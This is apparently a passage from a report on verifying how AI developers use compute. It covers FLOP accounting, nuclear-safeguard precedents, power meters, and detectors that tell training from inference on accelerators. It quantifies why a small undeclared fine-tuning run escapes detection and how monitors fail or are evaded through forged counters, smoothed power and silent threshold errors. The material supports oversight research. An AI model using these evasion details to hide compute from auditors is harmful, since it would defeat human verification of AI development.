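Even variants of one method give slightly different estimates. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count that includes attention over long passages. They reasonably call the gap of about 6% small, but it is enough compute for 620,000 example runs.

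According to earlier research cited by Erben and colleagues, hardware-based and parameter-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues therefore treat a gap as implausible, and as evidence that a developer has broken the rules, only if it exceeds a factor of 10. Suppose the example cluster's records show 102,000 accelerator-hours of declared training in a day, while the parameter-based estimate is half that. The two methods could ordinarily differ by this much, which is 51,000 accelerator-hours. The difference would have to exceed about 92,000 accelerator-hours to pass the factor-of-10 threshold.

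This tolerance suits the test's purpose, which is to catch a developer that greatly understates the compute behind a leading model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't establish fraud by itself, since both estimates use information from the developer. Direct verification would require access to the hardware.

They also recommend letting developers of very large models submit averages for the whole cluster. With 100,000 accelerators, hardware fails about every half hour, and they consider the individual logs too unwieldy to submit. These averages are good enough for estimating a large run but hide a run on eight accelerators.

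For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest other methods, such as mapping the large clusters and their owners. They cite the revoked American order, which required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The example cluster's peak speed is almost exactly at that threshold. With a complete map, a regulator would know which companies could carry out a large undeclared run, but any company on the map could also carry out a small one.

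### Explaining most of the accelerator-hours

An auditor may not need to estimate every item if the developer can show that most of the cluster was doing something else. In Scher and Thiergart's version of compute accounting, a data centre operator has a verifier check its registry of chip activity, then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

The operator can support this argument by showing either that particular chips did a particular job, for instance by letting the verifier re-run part of it, or that the chips couldn't have taken part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart's main example of the second approach is dividing a cluster into groups of perhaps 128 chips with only slow connections between groups. Large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips, so the verifier could rule out such a run without learning what each group was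 doing.

The argument is sound, but how much the operator has to explain depends on the violation. If a prohibited run needs a tenth of the example cluster, the operator has to explain a little over 90% of the accelerator-hours. To rule out the example run, the operator has to explain all but 3 of the 2.4 million accelerator-hours, or more than 99.9998%. Limits on connections don't help, because the run needs only eight accelerators and fits within one group.

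Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that even large runs are difficult to reconcile, because a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it used recomputation to save memory. The extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP equals the compute of 1.2 million example fine-tuning runs.

Baker and colleagues propose three ways of estimating what share of the compute went to declared work. All three must allow for differences in accelerator utilization, which can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well the developer has programmed the accelerator.

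The simplest option is to assume that declared work ran efficiently. The auditor counts the accelerator-hours in use and calculates how many of them the declared work should have needed:

accelerator-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilization).

Suppose the 102,000 accelerator-hours of declared training on the example cluster ran at 40% of peak speed, performing 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An auditor who assumes 50% will conclude that the work should have taken 81,600 accelerator-hours, leaving 20,400 unexplained even though the developer has declared everything. If the auditor assumes 40% when the developer reached 50%, the auditor will accept more hours than the work needed. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume a high utilization, so that undeclared work can't go unnoticed. To protect honest developers from false alarms, they suggest basing the assumption on what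 is achievable in practice, and even helping developers reach it.

An auditor could instead estimate how many operations the chips performed and compare that with the number the declared work required. Here the uncertainty comes from recomputation. If recomputation raises the 6 in the formula to 8, an auditor who assumes there was none will be unable to explain a quarter of an honest run's operations. In the example, that is 4.9 × 10²² FLOP, enough for nearly 12,000 example runs. Banning recomputation would remove this uncertainty, but Baker and colleagues warn that it would make training substantially less efficient.

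The remaining option is to compare sensor readings with the pattern a declared workload should produce and count the accelerator-hours that match. The error depends on how well the readings distinguish one kind of work from another.

These methods can work for the large runs they were designed for, though a big cluster makes even those harder to detect. A minimal large-scale run of 2.9 million accelerator-hours over two months would use 2% of the example cluster's supply. With the 1% errors in the table, the two-month detection limit is about 710,000 accelerator-hours if each day's errors are independent, so the auditor would easily find the run. If the errors are the same every day, the limit is 5.5 million and the auditor would miss the run nearly half the time. An auditor looking for large runs therefore has good reason to reduce systematic error. That would not be enough to detect the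 example fine-tuning run, because even the lower limit is 240,000 times too high.

### The precedent of nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have used the same statistics for decades. The IAEA checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons, and it closes a balance for each plant:

material unaccounted for = starting inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory.

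If a nuclear facility handles only separate items, inspectors can count them, and the difference between the recorded and actual amounts should be zero. If it handles powders or liquids, the IAEA expects a difference even when nothing is missing, because each measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment.

The IAEA measures losses against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. At reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, the IAEA expects the balance to have a standard deviation of 1%.

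In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) applies this to a plant such as Rokkasho in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. That fuel would contain about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium, so a 1% error is 75 kilograms, enough for nine bombs. Multiplying by 3.29 gives a detection limit of about 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first published the 246-kilogram figure in 1990.

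So the accounting at such a plant would have to be about 30 times more precise to find the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium in a year. To find the example run, the auditor would need 26,000 times more precision, even if the only error in the day's balance were 1% in the measured total.

Lyman also describes a case where the remainder was too large to ignore. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokaimura in Japan had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. Much of it was probably stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments for measuring it there had an uncertainty of about 15%, so the inspectors couldn't rule out that enough for a bomb was missing. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out old equipment and installing new equipment, and announced in 1996 that less than 10 kilograms remained unaccounted for.

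If nobody kept suitable records, an auditor of compute can't resolve an old remainder by measuring again. Plutonium stuck in a machine can still be weighed, but an accelerator-hour leaves only records and results.

### What nuclear inspectors added

The IAEA responded partly by changing its goal. Its expert advisers had recommended a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with less than 5% false alarms. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) recount in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the agency couldn't achieve this for one significant quantity, so it adopted a weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect. They object that the agency fitted the standard to the method. In his earlier paper, Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms because the danger is so great. But Kuperman and colleagues note that operators may ignore the alarms or switch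 the system off if they get too many.

Experts also proposed closing the balance more often, so that each balance would cover less material and contain less error. Miller calculated that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kilograms. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories have to rely on less accurate measurements of material still inside the equipment. The results have been mixed. In 2001, staff at the company running Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant described the plant's frequent accounting as fully operational. Four years later the company found a leak containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and its accounting staff had noticed the discrepancy only after eight months.

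A data centre could reconcile its declared runs with its total compute every hour without stopping work. The example cluster supplies 100,000 accelerator-hours each hour, so a 1% error would be 1,000 accelerator-hours, still enough for more than 300 example runs.

Nuclear inspectors have had more success with methods that don't depend on weighing everything. They put seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras over pools of used fuel. A broken seal is evidence that someone opened a tank, however little they took. They also wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse single particles, a few thousandths of a millimetre across, that can reveal past work with nuclear material. The closest equivalent for compute would be a record of which weights each job loaded and saved, because it would be as informative for a small job as for a large one.

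Kuperman and colleagues consider seals and cameras a useful addition to better accounting but no substitute for it, since these devices can't cover all of a reprocessing plant's pipes, valves and pumps. Commercial secrecy can also limit inspectors' access. In 2004, Brazil at first hid equipment at an enrichment plant behind walls and coverings for this reason, and AI developers would have similar concerns about their code and weights.

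All these measures apply to places that inspectors know about. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it, so that they can look for undeclared material and activities.

### Confirming one run and excluding all others

The Additional Protocol reflects a distinction between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. The IAEA draws separate conclusions about the two. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a website on nuclear disarmament, the agency concluded in one evaluation that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 countries. For another 105, it concluded only that the declared material did.

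A claim of knowledge removal has the same two parts: that the declared unlearning run took place, and that no later run reversed it.

The auditor can check the unlearning run using its log entry and the developer's evidence from that run alone, and might also re-run part of the job. Errors in accounting for the rest of the cluster's compute don't affect this check. Even a factor-of-2 discrepancy is tolerable, so if the declared run should have taken 3 accelerator-hours, a log entry between 1.5 and 6 is consistent with it. Baker and colleagues similarly note that a verifier can skip or simplify parts of their framework when checking only a positive claim about how someone used compute.

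Ruling out a relearning run takes complete records. Even 99.9% coverage would leave 2,400 accelerator-hours a day without records, enough for 800 example runs.

Sampling doesn't avoid the need for complete coverage. The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items to inspect:

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, D is the number of defective ones, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. Suppose the example cluster's log has 48,000 entries a day, as it would at the rate on Meta's research clusters, and that checking an entry always reveals what the job did. If a large undeclared project accounts for 1,000 of the entries, the auditor needs to check only 144 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a single entry is a relearning run, the auditor has to check 45,600.

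Strong evidence for the unlearning run can't make up for weak evidence about later runs. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is roughly as likely to detect a violation as its weakest part is. The auditor would also have to keep checking for relearning runs for as long as the developer has the model, whereas the unlearning run has to be confirmed only once.

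## What power meters can and cannot exclude

The records described so far come from the developer or its cloud provider. An auditor could instead fit its own electricity meter to a data centre's supply cables, so the readings wouldn't pass through any chip or software the developer controls. Every operation takes energy, so a cluster's energy use should set an upper limit on the computing it did. Large training runs also make a cluster's power draw rise and fall regularly, a pattern an auditor might recognise. The same three researchers tested both ideas in October 2026.

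### Why energy does not fix the number of operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write an accelerator's power as

power = r × operations per second + overhead,

where r is the energy per operation and the overhead is what the accelerator draws even when it does no computing. Suppose a meter reads 380 watts and the overhead is 80. If each operation takes 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the other 300 watts are enough for 300 trillion operations a second. If each takes 2 picojoules, they are enough for only 150 trillion. To decide between these answers the auditor has to know r, which varies from one job to another.

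An accelerator uses energy when its transistors switch, so the energy per operation depends on how much circuitry switches and at what voltage:

r = α × (C ÷ N) × V².

Here C is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in a clock cycle, N is the number of operations per cycle, and V is the supply voltage. A 32-bit multiplication takes more energy than an 8-bit one because it uses more circuitry. Energy also depends on the data, because a circuit that receives the same bits twice in a row switches little. Energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage, so raising the voltage by 10% raises it by 21%.

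To measure these effects, Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices on an A100 in every combination of five number formats, six kinds of data and two arrangements of the data in memory. The number format changed r by a factor of 13.5, the kind of data by 1.88 and the memory arrangement by 1.04. Across all combinations, r ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25. They couldn't control the chip's clock speed, which determines its voltage, so they assumed a further factor of about 1.5 from the usual range of supply voltages.

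Other experiments support the finding that data affects power draw. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an A100 drew 67% more power multiplying random matrices than matrices of fixed values, and another test that found differences of nearly 40%. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) concludes that how much the values change from one row or column to the next matters more than the values themselves.

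### The compute a reading leaves open

Kimpson and colleagues use β for the largest amount of hidden computing that an energy reading can't exclude. They express it as a fraction of declared capacity, which is what the accelerator could do in the same period at peak speed in the declared number format. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really took place. Then

β(h) = min[s h + b, (1 − h) γ].

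The values of s and b below follow from their measurements of 16-bit declared work on an A100.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of declared capacity that the declared work uses | 0 to 1 |
| s | Uncertainty in the energy per declared operation, divided by the lowest energy per hidden operation | 2.14 |
| b | Uncertainty in the overhead, converted into hidden operations as a share of capacity | 0.26 |
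| γ | Peak speed of hidden work in its own number format, divided by peak speed in the declared format | 2 |

The first expression in the brackets is the energy limit on hidden work. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the auditor's uncertainty about the energy needed for declared work grows with the amount of that work. The second expression is the time limit, since hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Hidden work must satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two.

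If declared work uses 10% of capacity, the energy limit is 0.47 and the time limit is 1.8, so β is 0.47. If it uses 90%, the time limit lowers β to 0.2. The worst case is 42%, where both limits are 1.16. β can exceed 1 because an A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At 42%, an auditor who knows the energy used and the number format of the declared work still can't exclude hidden work equal to the accelerator's whole declared capacity.

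The formula may be too pessimistic, because it takes the worst value of every uncertain quantity at once, and perhaps no real job could combine them. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ran pairs of jobs on an A100. Both jobs in a pair did the same declared work and used almost the same energy, but one also did extra work. The extra work reached 0.41 of capacity, at a level of declared work for which the formula gives 0.72. The true worst case on this accelerator is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and an energy reading is weak evidence anywhere in that range.

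### What the auditor gains from knowing more

An auditor who can narrow the uncertain quantities gets a lower β. Each row of the table adds knowledge or assumptions to those in the rows above it. The last column shows β multiplied by 24 hours.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | β | Accelerator-hours per accelerator per day, at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used, and number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 27.8 |
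| Energy per operation of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 8.2 |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as two tested language-model components | 0.071 | 1.7 |
| The accelerator was in use throughout | 0.059 | 1.4 |

β falls to 0.34 only if the auditor's hardware uses almost the same energy per operation as the developer's. Kimpson and colleagues allow a difference of 0.05 picojoules. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54. Their measurements on several A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, but they didn't compare different types of accelerator. The auditor also has to know the clock speed of the original run, because otherwise the voltage is uncertain and β stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues know of no way for an auditor to observe the clock speed today.

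The fall to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the hidden work. The least energy-intensive operations on an A100 took about 0.5 picojoules but computed nothing useful, while components of a real language model processing real text took at least 2.5. It seems reasonable to expect a relearning run to use more energy than the useless operations, but no fine-tuning run was measured, and 2.5 picojoules is not claimed as a minimum for all useful work. For the final step to 0.059, the auditor rules out the low overhead of a cold, unused chip. Measuring the overhead directly would bring β down to 0.030.

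Even 0.059 leaves room for 1.4 accelerator-hours at peak speed per accelerator per day. The example run takes 2.9 accelerator-hours at about 40% of peak speed, equivalent to about 1.2 at peak. If an H100 behaved like the A100 in these tests, a day's energy reading from one H100 would leave room for the whole run.

Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole facility. Each accelerator has its own limits, and the uncertainty depends on how the declared work is divided among the accelerators. They leave this as an open problem, so any scaling up is only illustrative. If 0.059 applied evenly across the example cluster, it would equal about 142,000 accelerator-hours a day at peak speed, enough for roughly 120,000 example runs.

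A facility meter would also have errors that don't arise on a single chip, because its reading includes cooling and the losses from converting grid power to the low voltage chips use. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) calculated these losses for a load that switched between high and low power once a second. Conversion was 89.45% efficient, compared with 90.96% for a steady load with the same average power. The data centre would therefore draw 1.7% more energy to deliver the same amount to the chips. On the example cluster, that extra energy would be enough for about 40,000 accelerator-hours a day.

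Meters closer to the chips would avoid some of these errors. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters might cover a whole data centre, but that precise readings for each chip could require modifying the servers to fit a sensor between the chip and its power supply.

### The rhythm of a large training run

An energy total does not record when the power was drawn, and that timing contains information about the kind of work. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators each process part of the data, then exchange results before starting the next step, and they draw less power during the exchange. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with computing taking 55% to 80% of each cycle and power falling by about 30% during the exchange.

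*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the power swings at 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s that compute in step and fall to idle power between bursts. Utilities have also observed such regular swings on the grid. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, that contained a cycle of about 0.40 hertz (Hz), or one every 2.5 seconds. Engineers at first mistook it for a grid stability problem.

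*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding the rhythm of training steps in the readings of a single facility meter. The usual approach is to calculate a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A perfectly regular cycle produces a sharp peak. Real training is less regular, because each step finishes only when the slowest accelerator does, and an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for minutes or hours. The peak then shifts to a different frequency, and a test that checks for a peak at a fixed frequency may miss it.

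Their line tracker follows the peak instead. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. Within a frame, it compares the strength of the variation at each of 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, with the median for that frame. It then searches for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

score = (sum of ln(strength ÷ median) along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames.

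A frequency with ten times the median strength adds 2.3 to the sum, and moving to the neighbouring frequency subtracts 1. The path can therefore follow a strong peak as it drifts, but jumping between random fluctuations adds little to the sum. The tracker uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best path without checking every possible one. The tracker reports training if the score exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.91 for a 1% false-alarm rate. One example of ordinary serving scored 0.73.

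### How well the tracker works

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on 400 simulated five-minute power records of a data centre, half of which included a large training run. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected every run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift they tried, 1.5 Hz. A test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz.

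Meter speed shouldn't be an obstacle to detection. The tracker worked with two or more readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, but detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. Meters that filter out fast variations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies. Cheerla notes that grid monitoring units commonly report 30 or 60 times a second.

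Deliberate evasion lowered the detection rate for a single five-minute record to as little as 27%. Large runs last much longer, and combining a whole day's records raised the detection rate to at least 87%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. A simple meter outside the developer's control could therefore be useful for detecting large runs.

All these rates come from simulations, which is the main reservation about them. The model of training uses published measurements, but Ko and Zhu had no public data from the newest AI data centres. Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of serving and haven't checked it against real readings. Some real rhythms are also too slow for the tracker, whose range goes down to about one cycle every three seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* describes measured swings that repeat from once a second to once every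 few tens of seconds. The power record used in *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) has its largest dips every 22 seconds. An auditor could track slower rhythms by using longer frames.

False alarms may be more common in a real building, because other equipment and workloads have rhythms too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that didn't train a model, including a power controller that cycled by itself and a serving system with regular bursts of requests. Classifiers that combined the tracker's score with other features labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. An auditor could ignore the rhythms of known equipment, but this might also exclude real training. The A100's power controller cycled at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, a range that includes the workload rhythm in Dominion's records.

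Grid rules may also weaken the signal. Fuller (2026), in *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective*, explains that Southern Company, an American utility, limits regular swings in a data centre's power because they can set off oscillations in the grid. According to Cheerla, the limit for swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz is 10 megawatts, well below the swings of a training run on 100,000 accelerators. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that meets such limits by using batteries in each rack to spread sudden changes over 30 seconds or more. A facility meter would then record little of a power pattern that repeats every second. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the auditor's meter on the batteries or between them and the accelerators, but this requires many more meters when the batteries are in the racks.

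### Why a small run does not register

The tracker looks for one dominant training run. The simulated data centres contain smaller runs whether or not they contain a large one.

| Part of the load | Share of peak power | With a large training run | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main workload | 90% | Training | Serving |
| Four smaller training runs | 5% in total | Present | Present |
| Four fine-tuning runs | 5% in total | Present | Present |

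The alarm threshold comes from the data centres in the last column, so the tracker counts fine-tuning as normal background. Each of those fine-tuning runs uses 1.25% of peak power, which would be 1,250 accelerators on the example cluster. The example run uses eight accelerators, or 0.008%, which makes it more than 150 times smaller than the fine-tuning runs the method is designed to ignore.

Kimpson and colleagues also reduced the main training run's share of the power, giving the rest to the background runs. The tracker still detected every run at 20%, the smallest share they tested, so its detection limit is probably lower. But 20% of the example cluster is 20,000 accelerators, or 2,500 times as many as the example run uses. The strength of a rhythm in the spectrum is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so if both runs' power varied by the same fraction, the example run's peak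 would be about 6 million times weaker than that of a run with a 20% share.

A more precise meter wouldn't reveal the example run. Kimpson and colleagues assume an error of 4 watts per reading on a load that peaks at 850 watts, and the example run, scaled to that load, would draw 0.07 watts. But random variation in the serving load is about 10,000 times stronger than the meter's error at the relevant frequencies, and would remain even with a perfect meter. A facility meter adds up every load in the building, unlike a current probe on a single accelerator.

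The run's rhythm is probably also weaker. Power drops mostly because many accelerators wait while they exchange results. On a single A100, which has no others to wait for, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%. Eight accelerators on one server do exchange results, but their short, fast connections should shorten the wait. The run would also end after 22 minutes, enough for only four complete five-minute records, whereas the auditor could collect evidence from a large run over a day.

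Even a tracker sensitive enough to find small runs could not easily distinguish prohibited ones at a large AI developer, where training goes on all the time and most of it is allowed. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method would also detect permitted fine-tuning and small training runs. To tell which run produced a rhythm in the power draw, and how large that run was, they would need the energy total, which only weakly limits how much computing the run could have used.

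## Telling training from other work on a single accelerator

A sensor on each accelerator avoids the facility meter's main problem, because the example run would dominate the readings of all eight accelerators for 22 minutes. In three 2026 studies, such readings could usually distinguish training from other work, often from a few seconds of data.

### What training looks like

A training step consists of the forward and backward passes described earlier, followed by an optimizer update that changes the weights. Answering a user requires only forward passes. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode).

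*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power draw of 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs ten times a second. The table combines descriptions from that paper and from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), which found that the optimizer update makes training stand out most.

| Work | Phase | What mainly limits the speed | Power draw |
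|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Forward pass | Arithmetic | High for a short time |
| Training | Backward pass | Arithmetic, about twice as much | Longer and more variable |
| Training | Optimizer update | Memory | A brief dip |
| Training | Saving a checkpoint | Writing to storage | Falls close to the level of an accelerator that is on but not computing |
| Serving | Prefill | Arithmetic | High for a short time |
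| Serving | Decode | Memory | Lower for a longer time |

The update causes a dip because it moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic. For each weight, the accelerator typically reads the weight, its correction and a couple of running averages, does a few operations and writes the results back. LoRA updates far fewer weights, so the dip is much shorter.

The amount of arithmetic alone isn't a reliable sign of training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, many chosen as difficult cases. In 101 of these, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range measured for training. Prefill is especially similar, since it is the same calculation as a forward pass. A detector therefore has to use how the readings change over time.

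### Reading the accelerator's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that NVIDIA accelerators already provide: GPU utilization, the share of time spent reading or writing memory, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the amounts of data sent to and received from the rest of the server.

They read the counters once a second, which is too slow to separate the phases of a fast training step. Faster readings would help little, because the counters average over time. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), the first two cover periods of between a sixth of a second and a second. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the standard power reading on an H100 is a one-second average, with an error of roughly 5%.

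These slow readings were still enough to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of accelerator, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, totalling about 117 accelerator-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (finished models in use) and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including the average power and how regularly it rose and fell.

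Their detector is a random forest, a set of decision trees that each classify a window by a series of yes-or-no tests on its statistics, with the most common classification taken as the result. It correctly classified 98.2% of windows from runs held out of its training data. It recognised 98.9% of the windows of training work and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

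A false-positive rate of 3.1% is high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so each accelerator that never trained a model would produce about 88 false flags a day. An auditor could ignore isolated flags and act only on several in a row. The example run would fill 44 windows on each of its eight accelerators, so even a rule that required many consecutive flags could catch it. Such a rule wouldn't help if some permitted job consistently resembled training, because the detector would wrongly flag every window.

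The collection included work much like the example run. In 152 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari split models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters across the accelerators of one server. When they built a detector with examples from eight types of accelerator and tested it on the ninth, it classified over 99% of ordinary, undisguised work correctly. Detectors built with examples from a single consumer chip often did worse than chance on data-centre chips, so an auditor would need examples from varied hardware.

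The main obstacle to using these counters is that software reports them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them, and that even an H100 has no sealed log. A cloud provider can use the counters to monitor a customer who doesn't control the host, but a developer that runs its own data centre can tamper with the readings.

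Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results depend on protecting the counters. Hardware would have to prevent the operator from changing the values, sign them so that nobody could substitute old readings, and check that the approved monitoring program was running. The counters seem accurate enough without interference. On a desktop computer doing ordinary work, a 1-watt rise in reported power corresponded to a 0.97-watt rise at the wall socket.

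### Putting a probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the accelerator's power cables to avoid using its software. The probe was a Rogowski coil, a loop that produces a voltage only when the current in the cables changes, so it can't replace an energy meter. It gives only one signal, but they read it about 10 million times a second.

The dataset consists of 930 five-second recordings from one H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. Of these, 680 cover 17 open models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, with ten recordings per model for each of four workloads: inference, ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, and fine-tuning with less frequent weight updates. The other 250 are of non-AI work or an idle accelerator.

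Gargiulo and Kulp's detector uses two random forests. The first separates AI work from other work, and the second separates training from inference. To test the detector on unfamiliar models, they repeatedly held out every recording of some models, trained it on the rest and tested it on the held-out recordings. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

The very fast sampling was unnecessary. Accuracy was still 94.6% with one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second. Nearly all the variation in the current was below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 cycles a second.

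The test was easier than real monitoring in two ways. The inference recordings covered only prefill, so the detector was never tested on decode, which takes up much of the time in ordinary serving. Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimizer update, whereas a real five-second window might fall between updates. Gargiulo and Kulp note that they tested only one accelerator, and that an auditor would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

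### Learning what declared work looks like

The detectors in both studies learned from labelled examples of training. An auditor could instead learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. Scher and Thiergart suggested giving an inspector temporary access to the code. The inspector would confirm that the accelerators were doing approved work and record their signals at the same time. Later, the inspector would compare new signals with these recordings and would need to see the code again only if they stopped matching.

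This approach needs no examples of prohibited work, and it doesn't depend on a detector built on other chips working on the developer's. But somebody has to establish what signal each declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues list this among the challenges of using physical signals for compute accounting, and suggest that a developer might be able to calculate the expected signal from a model of the job.

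*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) was the first test of the approach with a probe outside the chip. Kimpson, who also led the two studies of power meters in the previous section, recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, and all the AI work used one small model with 168 million parameters.

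The detector is an isolation forest. It repeatedly divides the reference recordings at random points and counts how many divisions it takes to separate one five-second window from all the others. An unusual window needs fewer divisions and gets a higher score. Kimpson built the forest from one set of declared recordings and set the threshold at the score that 5% of the windows in a second set exceeded. The monitor scored a new, overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were above the threshold.

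Kimpson then ran the monitor on a separate day's recordings, which contained short episodes of training within periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 scored episodes, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds. This count includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. The median delay from the first training step to a new alarm was 3 seconds. Changing the threshold or the alarm rule within a reasonable range didn't cause any misses.

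Relearning runs would last longer than the shortest of these episodes. Even the very small run by Ataee and Triantafillou would take about 15 seconds on an H100, by the earlier estimate. The example run is about 260 times as long as the shortest episode.

There is much less evidence on false alarms. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the accelerator was busy for only about 28 minutes of that time, all of it decode. The monitor raised no alarms during those minutes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour. The test day included no declared prefill.

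For comparison, Kimpson trained a detector of Gargiulo and Kulp's type on labelled examples from the same accelerator. It also detected all 188 episodes, but it raised three alarms during the 28 minutes of decode. This was a favourable test for that approach, since the detector didn't have to transfer to different hardware.

Detection was harder when the detector had learned from someone else's recordings. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published recordings and tried them on the new ones. The version that had learned from both ordinary and disguised training runs flagged every window of declared prefill as training. The version built without the disguised runs flagged 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the three hidden training runs in that comparison. The rebuilt detectors were somewhat less accurate than the originals even on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings,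 so this isn't an exact test of their work, but it does show that a detector built on examples from elsewhere can misclassify both permitted and prohibited work.

### How reference recordings fail

The monitor learns from reference recordings of declared work, so its performance depends critically on them. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, where the monitor keeps raising alarms on declared work, from silent ones, where it misses training but appears to work normally. The table shows what happened when the recordings left out some of the declared work.

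| Recordings used to build the detector | Recordings used to set the threshold | The 188 training episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill and idle | Decode and idle | All detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode and idle | All missed | None |

In the second row, the detector had no example of an idle accelerator and classified idling as undeclared work. This error makes the monitor useless, but the auditor would notice it immediately and could make new recordings.

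The third row is more dangerous because an honest mistake in sorting the recordings could disable the monitor without causing an alarm. The detector again had no example of idling, so it gave idle windows even higher scores than training. The threshold was set so that only 5% of the recordings used to set it could exceed it. Half of those recordings were of idling, which pushed the threshold up among the idle scores and above those of training.

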